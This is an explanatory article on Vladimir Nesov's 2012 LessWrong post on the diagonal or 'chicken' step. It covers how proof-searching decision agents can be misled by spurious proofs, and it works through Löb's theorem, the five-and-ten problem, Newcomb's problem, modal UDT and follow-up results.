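# Vladimir Nesov's "Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method" and the problem of spurious proofs

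## How a proof-searching agent can reject its best option

Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* is a decision theory post published on the forum LessWrong on 9 March 2012. Its central idea is a rule, called the diagonal step, for programs that choose by searching for proofs about their own actions. If such a program proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action. The rule keeps the program from rejecting a good action based on a proof that is valid only because the program rejects the action.

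Nesov was one of several LessWrong contributors trying to define precisely what it means for a deterministic program to choose. In decision theory, an agent normally compares what would happen under each option and takes the best one. But a deterministic program will take only one of its options, and anyone with its source code can in principle work out which. The program provably does not take the others, so it is not obvious what it means to ask what would happen if it took one of them.

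### Choosing by proof

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed an answer using two deterministic programs, an agent and a world. The agent returns a number, A, that stands for its action. The world calls the agent at some point in its run and returns a number, U, that stands for how good the result is, called the utility. The agent has the source code of both programs. (A program can contain its own source code through a standard technique called quining.) A and U are fixed numbers, like the hundredth digit of pi, but the agent hasn't computed them yet.

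The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "A = a implies U = u" in a formal system S. It then returns the action a paired with the largest u it has found. S could be Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which is strong enough to express facts about what programs return. S is *sound* if it proves only truths and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. The design is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced on LessWrong in 2009. Under UDT, an agent chooses the action or policy whose adoption by its own algorithm implies the best outcome. In proof-based UDT, "implies" means that S proves the implication.

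The problem comes from the word "implies". In classical logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the implication is true for any Q, so "if 7 is even, then 7 is a million" is a true sentence of arithmetic. Likewise, once S proves that A is not a, it also proves "A = a implies U = u" for every value of u, regardless of what action a would bring about.

Slepnev knew that his agent reasons from a false premise about every action except the one it takes, but he argued that this is harmless. If the agent could refute "A = a" during its search, it could then prove that a yields any utility, including an enormous one, so it would return a, and S would have proved a falsehood. This argument mostly holds for an agent that finishes its search and takes the largest value. It fails for an agent that stops at the first value it finds for each action, because that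 value might be low. A commenter under the post described a similar gap in a variant where the agent assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them. Suppose a world gives a utility of 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else, and the agent is nearly certain that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both of its beliefs turn out to be true.

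### Newcomb's problem as a program

Nesov's post makes the worry concrete with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into print in 1969. A very reliable predictor prepares two boxes. The small one always holds 1,000. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in the large one if it expects the player to take that box alone, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take both. In Slepnev's coding, which Nesov reuses, the predictor is simply a second call to the agent's own program:

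```
world:
    small = 1,000
    large = 1,000,000 when A = 1, and 0 when A = 2
    when A = 1, return large
    when A = 2, return large + small
```

Action 1 is taking only the large box, and action 2 is taking both. One short proof shows that if A = 1, the large box is full and the world returns 1,000,000. Another shows that if A = 2, the large box is empty and the world returns 1,000. Both proofs are valid for any agent that always returns 1 or 2, regardless of how it works internally. An agent that acts on these proofs takes only the large box.

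The proof-based version is meant to cover agents that recognise copies of themselves by deduction. If the calls to the agent are easy to spot, one could instead replace them with 1, then with 2, and run the world each time. But a world might contain a differently written program that always returns the same value as the agent, and substitution would miss it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives this as the reason for studying the proof-based version.

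Now suppose the search first finds a different pair, "A = 1 implies U = 0" and "A = 2 implies U = 1000". Since 1,000 is more than 0, the agent takes both boxes. This makes A = 1 false, so "A = 1 implies U = 0" is vacuously true. The other statement was true all along. The agent gets 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, even though S has proved nothing false and the proofs contain no errors.

A proof of that first statement is a *spurious proof*, meaning a valid proof that an action has some outcome, based only on the fact that the agent does not take the action. Nesov concludes that a correct inference system is not enough, because the decision depends on which true statements the system proves first. The system also has to be "natural" in some sense that makes it prove "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" before "A = 1 implies U = 0". Nesov illustrates the problem with an inference system that lists the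 two bad statements at the very beginning, and calls it contrived.

It also looks circular. The agent rejects the single box because of the proof, and the proof exists because the agent rejects the single box. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how such a loop can start even in a system that nobody has rigged.

### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which uses Löb's theorem to get proof-searching programs to cooperate, states the theorem for formal systems that include Peano arithmetic. If such a system S proves □P → P, where □P means "S proves P", then S proves P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts S will accept □P → P for every P, but S can prove it only for those P that it can prove anyway.

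The proof of the theorem constructs a sentence K that is provably equivalent in S to "if S proves K, then P". If S proves K, then it proves "if S proves K, then P". It also proves "S proves K", because S can verify its own proofs, and so it proves P. S can formalize this argument, so it proves "if S proves K, then S proves P". Combined with the theorem's assumption, "if S proves P, then P", this gives "if S proves K, then P", which is equivalent to K. So S proves K and, by the argument above, P.

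Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, apply the theorem to about the simplest decision there is. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The universe returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. The agent spends some time searching for a proof of any statement of the form

A = 5 implies U = x, and A = 10 implies U = y,

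where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One expects the search to come up empty and the agent to take the ten. In fact, if the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the five. Let P be the statement "A = 5 implies U = 5, and A = 10 implies U = 0".

1. Suppose S proves P.
2. Then the agent, with enough time, finds a proof of P, unless it has already found another statement in which x is larger than y.
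3. Either way, it returns 5.
4. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. A = 10 is false, which makes the second half of P true.
6. So if S proves P, then P. Steps 1 to 5 use only the two source codes, so S can prove this sentence.
7. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
8. The agent therefore does find its proof, and takes the five.

Because the search has a time limit, "S proves P" must mean "S proves P within the limit" throughout the argument, which works if the limit is long enough. Searching for longer doesn't help the agent. A very short search would have run out of time before finding the proof, and the agent would have ended up with ten dollars.

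The same argument seems as if it should also work for the mirror image, "A = 5 implies U = 0, and A = 10 implies U = 10". Readers raised this in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the LessWrong version of the same material, and one of them, Eigil Rischel, explained why the argument works only for 5. The agent needs to find a proof to return 5, but it returns 10 by default if it finds no proof favouring 5. Suppose S proves the mirror statement. To conclude that A = 10, S would also have to prove that it does not prove any statement favouring 5. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would have to assume its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

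The default action determines which bill the agent's faulty reasoning leads it to take, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in choosing it. If the two bills' roles were reversed, the same reasoning would make the agent take the ten. Demski replies in the comments that some asymmetry is unavoidable because a proof search has to go in some order, and that people who build theorem provers don't usually ask whether that order affects which theorems are true. Demski also recalls that someone once seriously proposed a very similar agent.

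An agent without a default can also go wrong. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that looks for a value for each action and then takes the action with the highest value, and derives A = 5 for it in a similar way. Benson-Tilsen marks two steps of the derivation that do not always hold. Both infer from "a proof exists" that "the agent will find that proof". This inference requires S to prove something about the order of the search, for instance that any proof of "A = 10 implies U = 0" comes before any proof that gives A = 10 another value, so the danger for this agent depends on how much it can prove about its own search. The steps must fail in some cases, since otherwise the same reasoning would also prove A = 10 and S would be inconsistent.

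In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein traces the fault to the comparison of actions. An agent that acts as soon as it has proved "A = a implies that the goal is achieved" relies only on a theorem about the action it then takes, so the antecedent is true and the implication cannot be vacuous. An agent that looks for the best action must also assign values to the actions it will reject, and implications about those actions are vacuously true because their antecedents are false. A less ambitious agent, which has a fallback action and switches only when it proves that another action is better, can have the same problem. It can prove that the fallback is nearly worthless and switch, which makes the statement it proved vacuously true.

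### Slepnev's example of March 2012

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein as the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another contributor, orthonormal, asked for a formal version. Slepnev supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* on 25 March 2012, sixteen days after Nesov's post.

Slepnev's agent starts with a proof that another program supplies. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a is best, meaning that A = a implies U = u and that any other action implies a utility of at most u, the agent returns a. If the proof fails the check, the agent tries to solve the problem on its own. The utility is 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. A proof cannot quote itself in full, so Slepnev lets its statements refer to Q, the program that generates the proof.

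Let X be the statement "A = 1 implies U = 5, and A ≠ 1 implies U is at most 5", where A is what the agent returns on receiving Q's output. Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then outputs it. X is provable even though the world returns 10 for every action other than 1. To see why, suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and returns 1, and the world returns 5. Both halves of X therefore hold, the second because A ≠ 1 is false. S can formalise this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q's search therefore succeeds, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

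The proof the agent checked was valid. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent cannot use just any source of valid proofs, since valid proofs can make it choose arbitrary actions. It is less clear whether the problem extends to ordinary proof searches. Nesov points out in a comment that Q is peculiar because it ignores the natural proofs and accepts only the spurious one, whereas an ordinary search accepts any proof. When orthonormal asked whether someone could construct a world where even an ordinary search by length finds a spurious proof first, Slepnev did not know. Another commenter, gRR, tried several constructions but did not convince him.

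Spurious proofs can also cause trouble without a malicious Q. Slepnev alters the world so that it runs a long computation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow that computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch of the program and stays about the same length. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof is much shorter than the natural one. A designer who makes the search start with the actions likely to have short proofs, a seemingly harmless way to save time, may then get a spurious proof by accident.

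Demski and Garrabrant find the same thing in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that looks for any proofs about its two actions, shortest first, takes the ten because the natural proofs are very easy. If the universe returns the same values by a more complicated route, the shortest proof is spurious. A good result doesn't rule out a spurious proof. If Slepnev's long branch returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the right choice, but the agent may still choose it because of a spurious proof.

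Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour often doesn't solve the problem, though people commonly expect it to, since no real agent is certain of what it will do. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95 per cent. Using probabilities also adds a difficulty, because the probability of an outcome given an action is a ratio, and that ratio is 0/0 for an action the agent knows it won't take. They make more progress with epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability so that it can learn the results.

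Nesov's remedy stays within logic and targets the fact that a spurious proof relies on, which is that the agent does not take the action. No ordinary choice of S makes this fact unprovable, because the agent is a program that halts, and a step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof of what it returns. The timing of such a proof can vary, however. After the agent has acted, a proof that it did not take the other option is harmless. Before then, the same proof would let the agent prove that the option has any value at all, including one low enough to rule it out. The diagonal step is therefore there to ensure that no proof about the agent's own action arrives before it decides.

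## Adding the diagonal step when provability can be checked outright

Nesov introduces the diagonal step through the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a Universal Predictor existed, an algorithm that answers this correctly for every program. Then someone could write a program that runs the Predictor on the program's own source code, loops forever if the Predictor outputs "stops", and stops if it outputs "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so no Universal Predictor can exist.

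The trick also works against more limited predictors, which can exist, provided that the program knows how they work and has enough computing power to run them. It doesn't always make the predictions wrong, because a predictor designed never to err will make no prediction about a program that would contradict it. A proof-searching agent needs to guard against predictions by its own formal system S. If S is sound and the agent takes any action that S proves it will not take, then S never proves that the agent will not take a particular action.

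Nesov formulated the rule in April 2011, during a discussion on a decision theory mailing list about how to make sure that agents find the intended proofs. His wording at the time was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December 2011, Slepnev published a model that uses the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. Slepnev called the rule "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule. Nesov's March 2012 post presents it as one use of a general method for making decisions unpredictable.

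### The oracle agent

A program can't normally check whether S proves a statement, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof. Slepnev gets around this with a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether any given program stops. The agent uses it to check whether a program that searches for a proof of the statement would stop. The halting oracle thus serves as a *provability oracle*, which determines at once whether S proves the statement. Nobody could build such an agent, but it doesn't need the arbitrary maximum proof length used in Slepnev's 2010 agent.

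An ordinary agent's run amounts to a proof of what it returns, and the oracle removes this obstacle too. When the oracle answers that no proof exists, there is no general way to prove in S that the answer is correct, so the agent's run can't always be reproduced in S to the end. One reader objected that a halting oracle isn't defined for programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent uses the oracle only on proof searches, which are ordinary programs. S needs some assumptions about the oracle because it proves statements about an agent that uses one, but Slepnev thought it enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

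The agent works in three steps:

1. If S proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A = a implies U = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the diagonal step. To show that this agent takes only the large box in Newcomb's problem, Slepnev uses two lemmas.

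*Lemma 1.* S proves "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 implies U = 1,000". The two short proofs from the world's source code work for any agent, including this one.

*Lemma 2.* S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "A = 1 implies U = 42". By Lemma 1, it also proves "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000". U can't be both, so S proves A ≠ 1. Step 1 then makes the agent return 1, so S has proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound. The same argument covers action 2.

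Step 2 therefore finds 1,000,000 for the large box alone and 1,000 for both boxes, and step 3 returns 1. Lemma 2 rules out spurious proofs such as the proof of "A = 1 implies U = 0", which made Nesov's example agent take both boxes.

The diagonal step never fires in this argument. It would fire only if S proved A ≠ a, and firing would make that theorem false, so a sound S proves no such theorem. The step still matters because including it changes the agent, and therefore which statements about the agent are true and provable, while the axioms of S stay the same. As a result, adding the assumption A = a to S creates no contradiction for any action a. The agent can then work out the consequences of each action without every statement following from the assumption.

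### Why S has to be sound

Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent if the agent returned 1 after S had proved A ≠ 1. A reader called Misha pointed out the mistake, and Slepnev changed the word to "unsound". S would have proved a falsehood, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved A = 1, which doesn't follow from the agent returning 1.

For the first action that step 1 checks, the consistency of S is enough to rule out a proof that the agent doesn't take it. If S proves A ≠ 1, it can verify that it does and so prove that the agent returns 1, which is a contradiction. For the second action, S would also have to prove that the check on the first found no proof, which means proving that there is something S does not prove.

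Commenters under Slepnev's post worked out what can go wrong in that case. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Let S be this system together with a correct description of the oracle, and let the agent check action 1 first. S proves that S is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves "S proves A ≠ 1". S therefore proves that step 1 returns 1, so it proves A = 1 and hence A ≠ 2. The real agent asks the oracle about action 1 and learns that S does not prove A ≠ 1. It then asks about action 2, learns that S does prove A ≠ 2, and returns 2. In Newcomb's problem, the diagonal step thus makes the agent take both boxes and get 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

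Soundness is also why S can't prove Lemma 2, as Slepnev confirmed when a reader asked. According to the lemma, there are statements S does not prove, so proving the lemma in S would amount to proving S's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. The proof that the agent takes one box therefore needs a stronger system. If S is Peano arithmetic, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) is probably strong enough.

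Another reader thought that the proof undermined itself, because it shows that A = 1, and hence that A ≠ 2, which should make the agent return 2 in step 1. But only theorems of S trigger step 1, and the proof is not in S. The agent would work just as well with ZFC as its S, but proving that it works would then require assuming that ZFC is sound.

### Getting the same result from the search order

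The diagonal step makes some people uneasy. Benson-Tilsen writes that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its source code would keep the rule. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed a gentler version, which drops step 1 and has the agent ignore any action that S proves it will not take when it compares utilities. But if S proves A = 1, this agent ignores every other action and so takes action 1 regardless of the consequences.

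A better candidate is the order in which the agent looks for utilities. Slepnev's step 2 needs just one utility for each action, and without step 1 there might be several to find. Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out what such an agent does when it has no diagonal step and knows its own search order.

The agent has finitely many actions and a provability oracle for Peano arithmetic (PA), which the paper assumes to be sound. For each action a, the agent tries the action's possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first utility u for which PA proves "A = a implies U = u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action. The utility must depend only on which action the agent takes, and the world must be "transparent", meaning that PA proves the true consequence of every action.

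Under these assumptions, the agent can record only an action's true utility or the first utility it tries for that action. If it records a wrong utility, PA has proved two different utilities for the same action, so PA proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every utility for that action, so the agent records the first one it tries. PA can also prove that these are the only two possibilities.

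Leaving ties aside, action k *dominates* action i if both the true utility of k and the first utility tried for k are higher than the first utility tried for i. By the theorem, the agent takes the action that dominates every action with a higher true utility and is not dominated by any action with a lower true utility. Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one such action always exists.

In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the five and action 2 taking the ten. Suppose that the agent tries 1 first for action 1, and 0 first for action 2. Action 1 dominates action 2, because its true utility, 5, and its first-tried utility, 1, are both higher than 0. So the agent takes the five. Löb's theorem supplies the mechanism:

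1. Suppose PA proves A ≠ 2.
2. Then PA proves every utility for action 2, and the agent records 0, the first it tries.
3. For action 1 it records either 1 or 5. Both are higher than 0, so it does not take action 2.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves A ≠ 2, then A ≠ 2".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 2.

The agent therefore records 0 for the ten and takes the five. With an oracle and a known search order, the existence of a proof now guarantees that the agent finds it.

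Now suppose the agent tries 10, the highest possible utility, first for both actions. If PA proved A ≠ 2, the agent would record 10 for action 2. It would then take action 2, since no utility is higher and action 2 wins ties, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so no such proof exists, and the agent takes the ten. In terms of the theorem, action 1 no longer dominates action 2, because 5 is not higher than 10.

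Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that this is the only kind of order that guarantees the best result when the designer knows only the actions and the possible utilities. For every action, the agent must first try a value at least as high as any possible utility. If the action with the lowest first-tried value started below some possible utility, then another action would dominate it in any world where that other action has that utility. The agent would then never take the dominated action, however much it is worth.

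If the first value is infinity, the search order does the same job as the diagonal step. PA can prove that an action yields infinity only by proving that the agent does not take it, so trying infinity first checks for that proof. If the agent finds one, it records infinity for that action and ranks it above any action with an ordinary utility. The paper's slogan is that playing chicken is the only way to win, but the result covers only agents of this design in transparent worlds. Slepnev had already noted that games between non-identical agents often leave some actions without any provable utility.

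### From best to worst

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an algorithm with this order built in. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first action a for which PA proves that A = a implies that outcome. If it finds no such action for any outcome, it returns a default action.

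In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, an agent gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. The algorithm first looks for an action that provably yields 3. It finds none, because the two agents always do the same thing. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

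The algorithm has no separate diagonal step and doesn't need one when it reasons about itself. Suppose PA proved A ≠ a. Then it would also prove that A = a implies the best outcome, so the search would stop while checking that outcome. The algorithm couldn't return a, because that would make PA's theorem false. It would have to return another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and the agent would get that outcome because it actually takes that action. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA doesn't rule out any action and all the implications it proves are genuine.

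The first possibility does occur, so spurious proofs can survive. In a comment on Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (the Alignment Forum's copy is dated 2017, but readers were discussing the post by November 2014), Fallenstein gives the five-and-ten problem as an example. If the agent checks the ten first, PA proves that it takes the ten, and so PA also proves that taking the five yields 10. The agent still takes the ten. Orthonormal replied that one needs to eliminate only the "malignant" spurious proofs.

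Slepnev's post formulates this kind of agent, known as modal UDT, in provability logic, where □P means "PA proves P". In the simplest case, the agent's action is a sentence A, the outcome it wants is a sentence O, and A is defined to be true exactly when □(A → O) is. Suppose the world makes O true exactly when A is false. Then A → O is equivalent to "not A", so A is true exactly when PA proves that A is false. This is the diagonal step, which follows from the definitions without being written into the agent. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so A is false and the agent gets the outcome it wants.

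Slepnev remarked in the comments that the chicken rule was gone, and couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 model looks for only one utility per action, and that the alternative probably hadn't been obvious at the time. Demski pointed out that the rule is still implicit, because if the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove arbitrarily good outcomes for that action, and so will want to take it. Slepnev had defended the 2010 agent similarly, and the best-first order makes that defence hold. An optimality result for modal UDT covers worlds where the outcome provably depends only on the action, given a strong enough proof system. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked that this result should hold with either the explicit step or the best-first search.

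### Judging another agent

The search order no longer protects the algorithm against spurious proofs when it evaluates another agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider a world with three actions, High, Med and Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1, and an agent that always plays Low. They ask the algorithm which action would have been best for this agent. PA easily proves that the agent does not play Med, so it proves that playing Med implies an outcome of 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it returns Med. If it checks High first, it correctly returns High, but it would have accepted Med on equally good evidence.

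When the algorithm reasons about itself, a proof of A ≠ Med would conflict with PA's soundness, because the algorithm's answer is also the agent's action. Here the agent plays Low whatever the algorithm returns, so A ≠ Med is true and soundness doesn't rule out a proof of it.

Soares had given the same example in an earlier forum post, *A different angle on UDT*, and explained why the algorithm does better on itself. Predicting what the algorithm will do requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. A version that searched for proofs in ZFC could prove this, and it would give bad advice to an agent that uses PA. Soares wanted a theory that picks High for the agent that always plays Low, but wasn't convinced that such a theory is possible, or even that the question is meaningful without more context.

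Fallenstein's reply, *Third-person counterfactuals*, settles for an algorithm that sometimes gives no answer. The algorithm treats an action as leading to an outcome only if PA proves the implication and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. For the agent that always plays Low, it returns "don't know" for both High and Med. Fallenstein considers this reasonable because a world might contain several programs that always return Low, and it would be unclear which of them to imagine returning something else.

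## Adding the diagonal step with a limited proof search

A real program has no oracle, but Nesov points out that it doesn't need one, because the diagonal step has to cover only the part of the search before the decision. The designer then needs to know in advance how long that part can last.

### The finite version

In Newcomb's problem the designer can know this, because the proofs of "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 implies U = 1,000" depend only on the world's source code. Let L be the length of the longer proof. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length will have a utility for both actions by the time it finishes length L, so it decides then at the latest. With L known, the agent works as follows:

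1. Go through all proofs in S, shortest first, up to a threshold length. If one proves A ≠ a, return a. If one proves A = a, return some other action.
2. If there is no such proof, go through the proofs again and record the first utility u found for each action a in a statement "A = a implies U = u".
3. Return the action with the highest recorded utility.

Setting the threshold to L stops the agent from finding a proof about its own action before it decides, but it doesn't rule out spurious proofs. A proof of "A = 1 implies U = 0" doesn't have to establish A ≠ 1 first, so it might fit within L symbols even if every proof of A ≠ 1 is longer. Step 1 would then find no proof of A ≠ 1, and step 2 could record 0 for the large box.

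Nesov therefore raises the threshold. Suppose that "A = 1 implies U = 0" and "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" both have proofs of at most L symbols. As in Slepnev's Lemma 2, they can be combined into a proof of A ≠ 1, with length at most 2L + c, where c covers the few lines needed to combine them. If the threshold is at least 2L + c, step 1 would find this proof and make its conclusion false, so a sound S has no proof of a wrong utility within L symbols. This is the same guarantee that the oracle gave, but it requires knowing L.

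The longer search takes much more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alphabet has 10 symbols, L = 6 and c = 2. There are about 1.1 million strings of up to 6 symbols, and about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ of up to 14. A program that checks a million strings a second would finish the shorter search in about a second and the longer one in three and a half years. Real proofs are much longer than 6 symbols, and a complicated world makes them longer still. A threshold of 2L + c would still cover the short spurious proof in Slepnev's example of March 2012, but the long computation there makes L larger, and the search time rises exponentially with L.

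### Why consistency is enough

Nesov states the guarantee for a sound S, but the finite version only needs S to be consistent. The oracle agent needed soundness because S can't prove that an unlimited search through its own proofs finds nothing. Here the search is finite, so if S proves A ≠ 2 within the threshold, the agent reaches that proof after a definite number of steps and returns 2. S can check each step, including those where the agent examined an earlier proof and moved on. S therefore also proves A = 2, which makes it inconsistent.

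The consistent but unsound system that makes the oracle agent take both boxes is harmless when the proof search is limited. That system proves that a proof of A ≠ 1 exists, but it correctly decides whether any particular finite list of proofs contains one.

S can also prove what the agent finally does, but only with a proof too long for the agent to have found in step 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called AntiBot that is little more than a finite diagonal step. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect in a prisoner's dilemma. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound S has no such proof and AntiBot defects. S can prove that AntiBot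 defects by working through the whole finite search, but that proof is longer than k symbols.

### Whether L stays fixed

In a comment on Nesov's post, endoself pointed out that the threshold is part of the agent's source code, so raising it can lengthen proofs about the agent and so increase L. The designer would then have to raise the threshold again, and for some agents this might never end. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the intended proofs don't refer to how the agent works. In general, the designer needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the threshold is raised to 2L + c.

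How the program stores the threshold can determine whether a proof that quotes it is short enough. In the toy example, the number of strings to check has 15 digits, so a proof that had to quote it could not fit in 6 symbols. If the program stores the threshold as a maximum length instead, the proof only has to quote "14".

### Keeping the conditional predictable

If an agent hides its action from its own proof search, it might also hide it from other agents. That would be a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents can both cooperate if each can prove that its cooperation implies the other's and its defection implies the other's defection. If they can prove nothing about each other, they are likely to defect.

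Nesov answers that the diagonal step only has to block proofs of the unconditional statement. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two actions and C for cooperation. "A₁ = C" must have no proof within the threshold, but "A₁ = C implies A₂ = C" can still have one, and the agents need only the second statement to cooperate. This is *conditional predictability*: S can prove an event given an assumption about the agent's action, but not without it. The large box in Newcomb's problem has the same property, since S quickly proves what the box contains given each action but has no short proof of which action the agent takes.

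Nesov suggested in the comments that this may be what it means for an agent to control an event. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world are opponents that it should make unpredictable, and thought the problem might make the approach unworkable. Nesov replied that the post collects uses of one trick and isn't a complete decision algorithm. Perhaps an agent should make all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as they stay conditionally predictable. The post lists this as an open problem.

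For the prisoner's dilemma, Nesov says only that cooperation seems possible for simple agents without the diagonal step and for oracle agents with it. The post has no proof of cooperation between two agents that both use the diagonal step with a limited proof search.

Duclaux and colleagues prove results about two bounded programs that act on conditionals of this kind. One, CIMCIC, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, you cooperate". No opponent can exploit it, because whenever it cooperates, the conditional is a theorem and its premise is true, so the opponent cooperates too. CIMCIC also has a kind of diagonal step, because a short enough proof that it defects would prove the conditional vacuously and make it cooperate.

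The other program, DIMCID, defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell had written in 2022 that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In fact, once k is large enough, it defects against every program:

1. Suppose S has a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. Then "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so S proves "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", whatever the opponent does.
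3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.
4. S can follow steps 1 to 3, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, S does have a short proof that DIMCID defects.

This spurious proof arises in an ordinary bounded search, with no rigged proof supplier, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked the argument in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. A finite diagonal step would prevent it against an unconditional cooperator. S easily proves that this opponent cooperates. Adding a proof of DIMCID's conditional gives a proof that DIMCID defects, which is only slightly longer than the two combined. If DIMCID first searched up to that length for a proof that it defects, and cooperated on finding one, a consistent S could not contain such a proof, so it could not contain the spurious proof either.

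### When the agent is stronger than the predictor

The last part of Nesov's post addresses "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem that Slepnev posed in 2011. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the prediction before choosing. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes then yields 1,000 more, so the agent takes both. Even the weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent ends up with 1,000, and would have done better with less computing power.

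Nesov argues that the agent needs more than one possible prediction to compare, just as it needs more than one possible action, so it should keep itself from predicting the predictor's choice. In his setup, the predictor searches, with whatever power it has, for a proof that the agent takes only the large box. If the search fails, it predicts that the agent takes both. If the predictor is sound, it predicts one box only when the agent takes one box. The agent then adds a new diagonal step: it searches for a limited time for a proof that the predictor will predict one box, and takes both boxes if it finds such a proof. This would make the predictor wrong, so the agent doesn't find a proof. Nesov hoped that this would also leave the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to reason about.

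Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then predict that the agent takes both boxes. Nesov replied that the predictor is still supposed to expect one box. The agent shouldn't be able to infer this unconditionally within its limited search, but it should be able to infer that the predictor expects one box *if* the agent takes one box.

Wei Dai wrote that neither he nor Slepnev understood this answer. If the predictor predicts one box, a record of its run proves this, and the proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks all proofs up to that length must find it. The diagonal step can't keep the agent from finding the proof, so it could only stop the predictor from predicting one box.

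Nesov replied that the agent never searches that far, because it finds the conditional proof early and acts on it after using only a small part of its computing power. This meets Wei Dai's objection, but it requires a threshold long enough to rule out spurious proofs that would compete with the conditional one, and too short for the search to reach the record of the predictor's run. Nesov didn't show that such a threshold exists, and the post leaves proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor expects it to as an open problem.

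### Later attempts

Later in March 2012, Slepnev posed an easier variant, the limited predictor problem. Much of the credit for it goes to Wei Dai. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished, assumes it will take both boxes. An agent with a halting oracle solves this when N is large enough. The oracle does the long searches instantly, so the agent's running time has a provable bound, and if that bound is below N, S proves that the prediction will be correct.

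Without an oracle, the outcome depends on how compactly one can write N. Suppose N has no description shorter than its own digits. The predictor's source code has to contain N, and a proof about the world has to quote that code, so the proof has at least as many symbols as N has digits. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are more than N strings of that length. An agent that searches through all of them runs out of time before it finds the proof.

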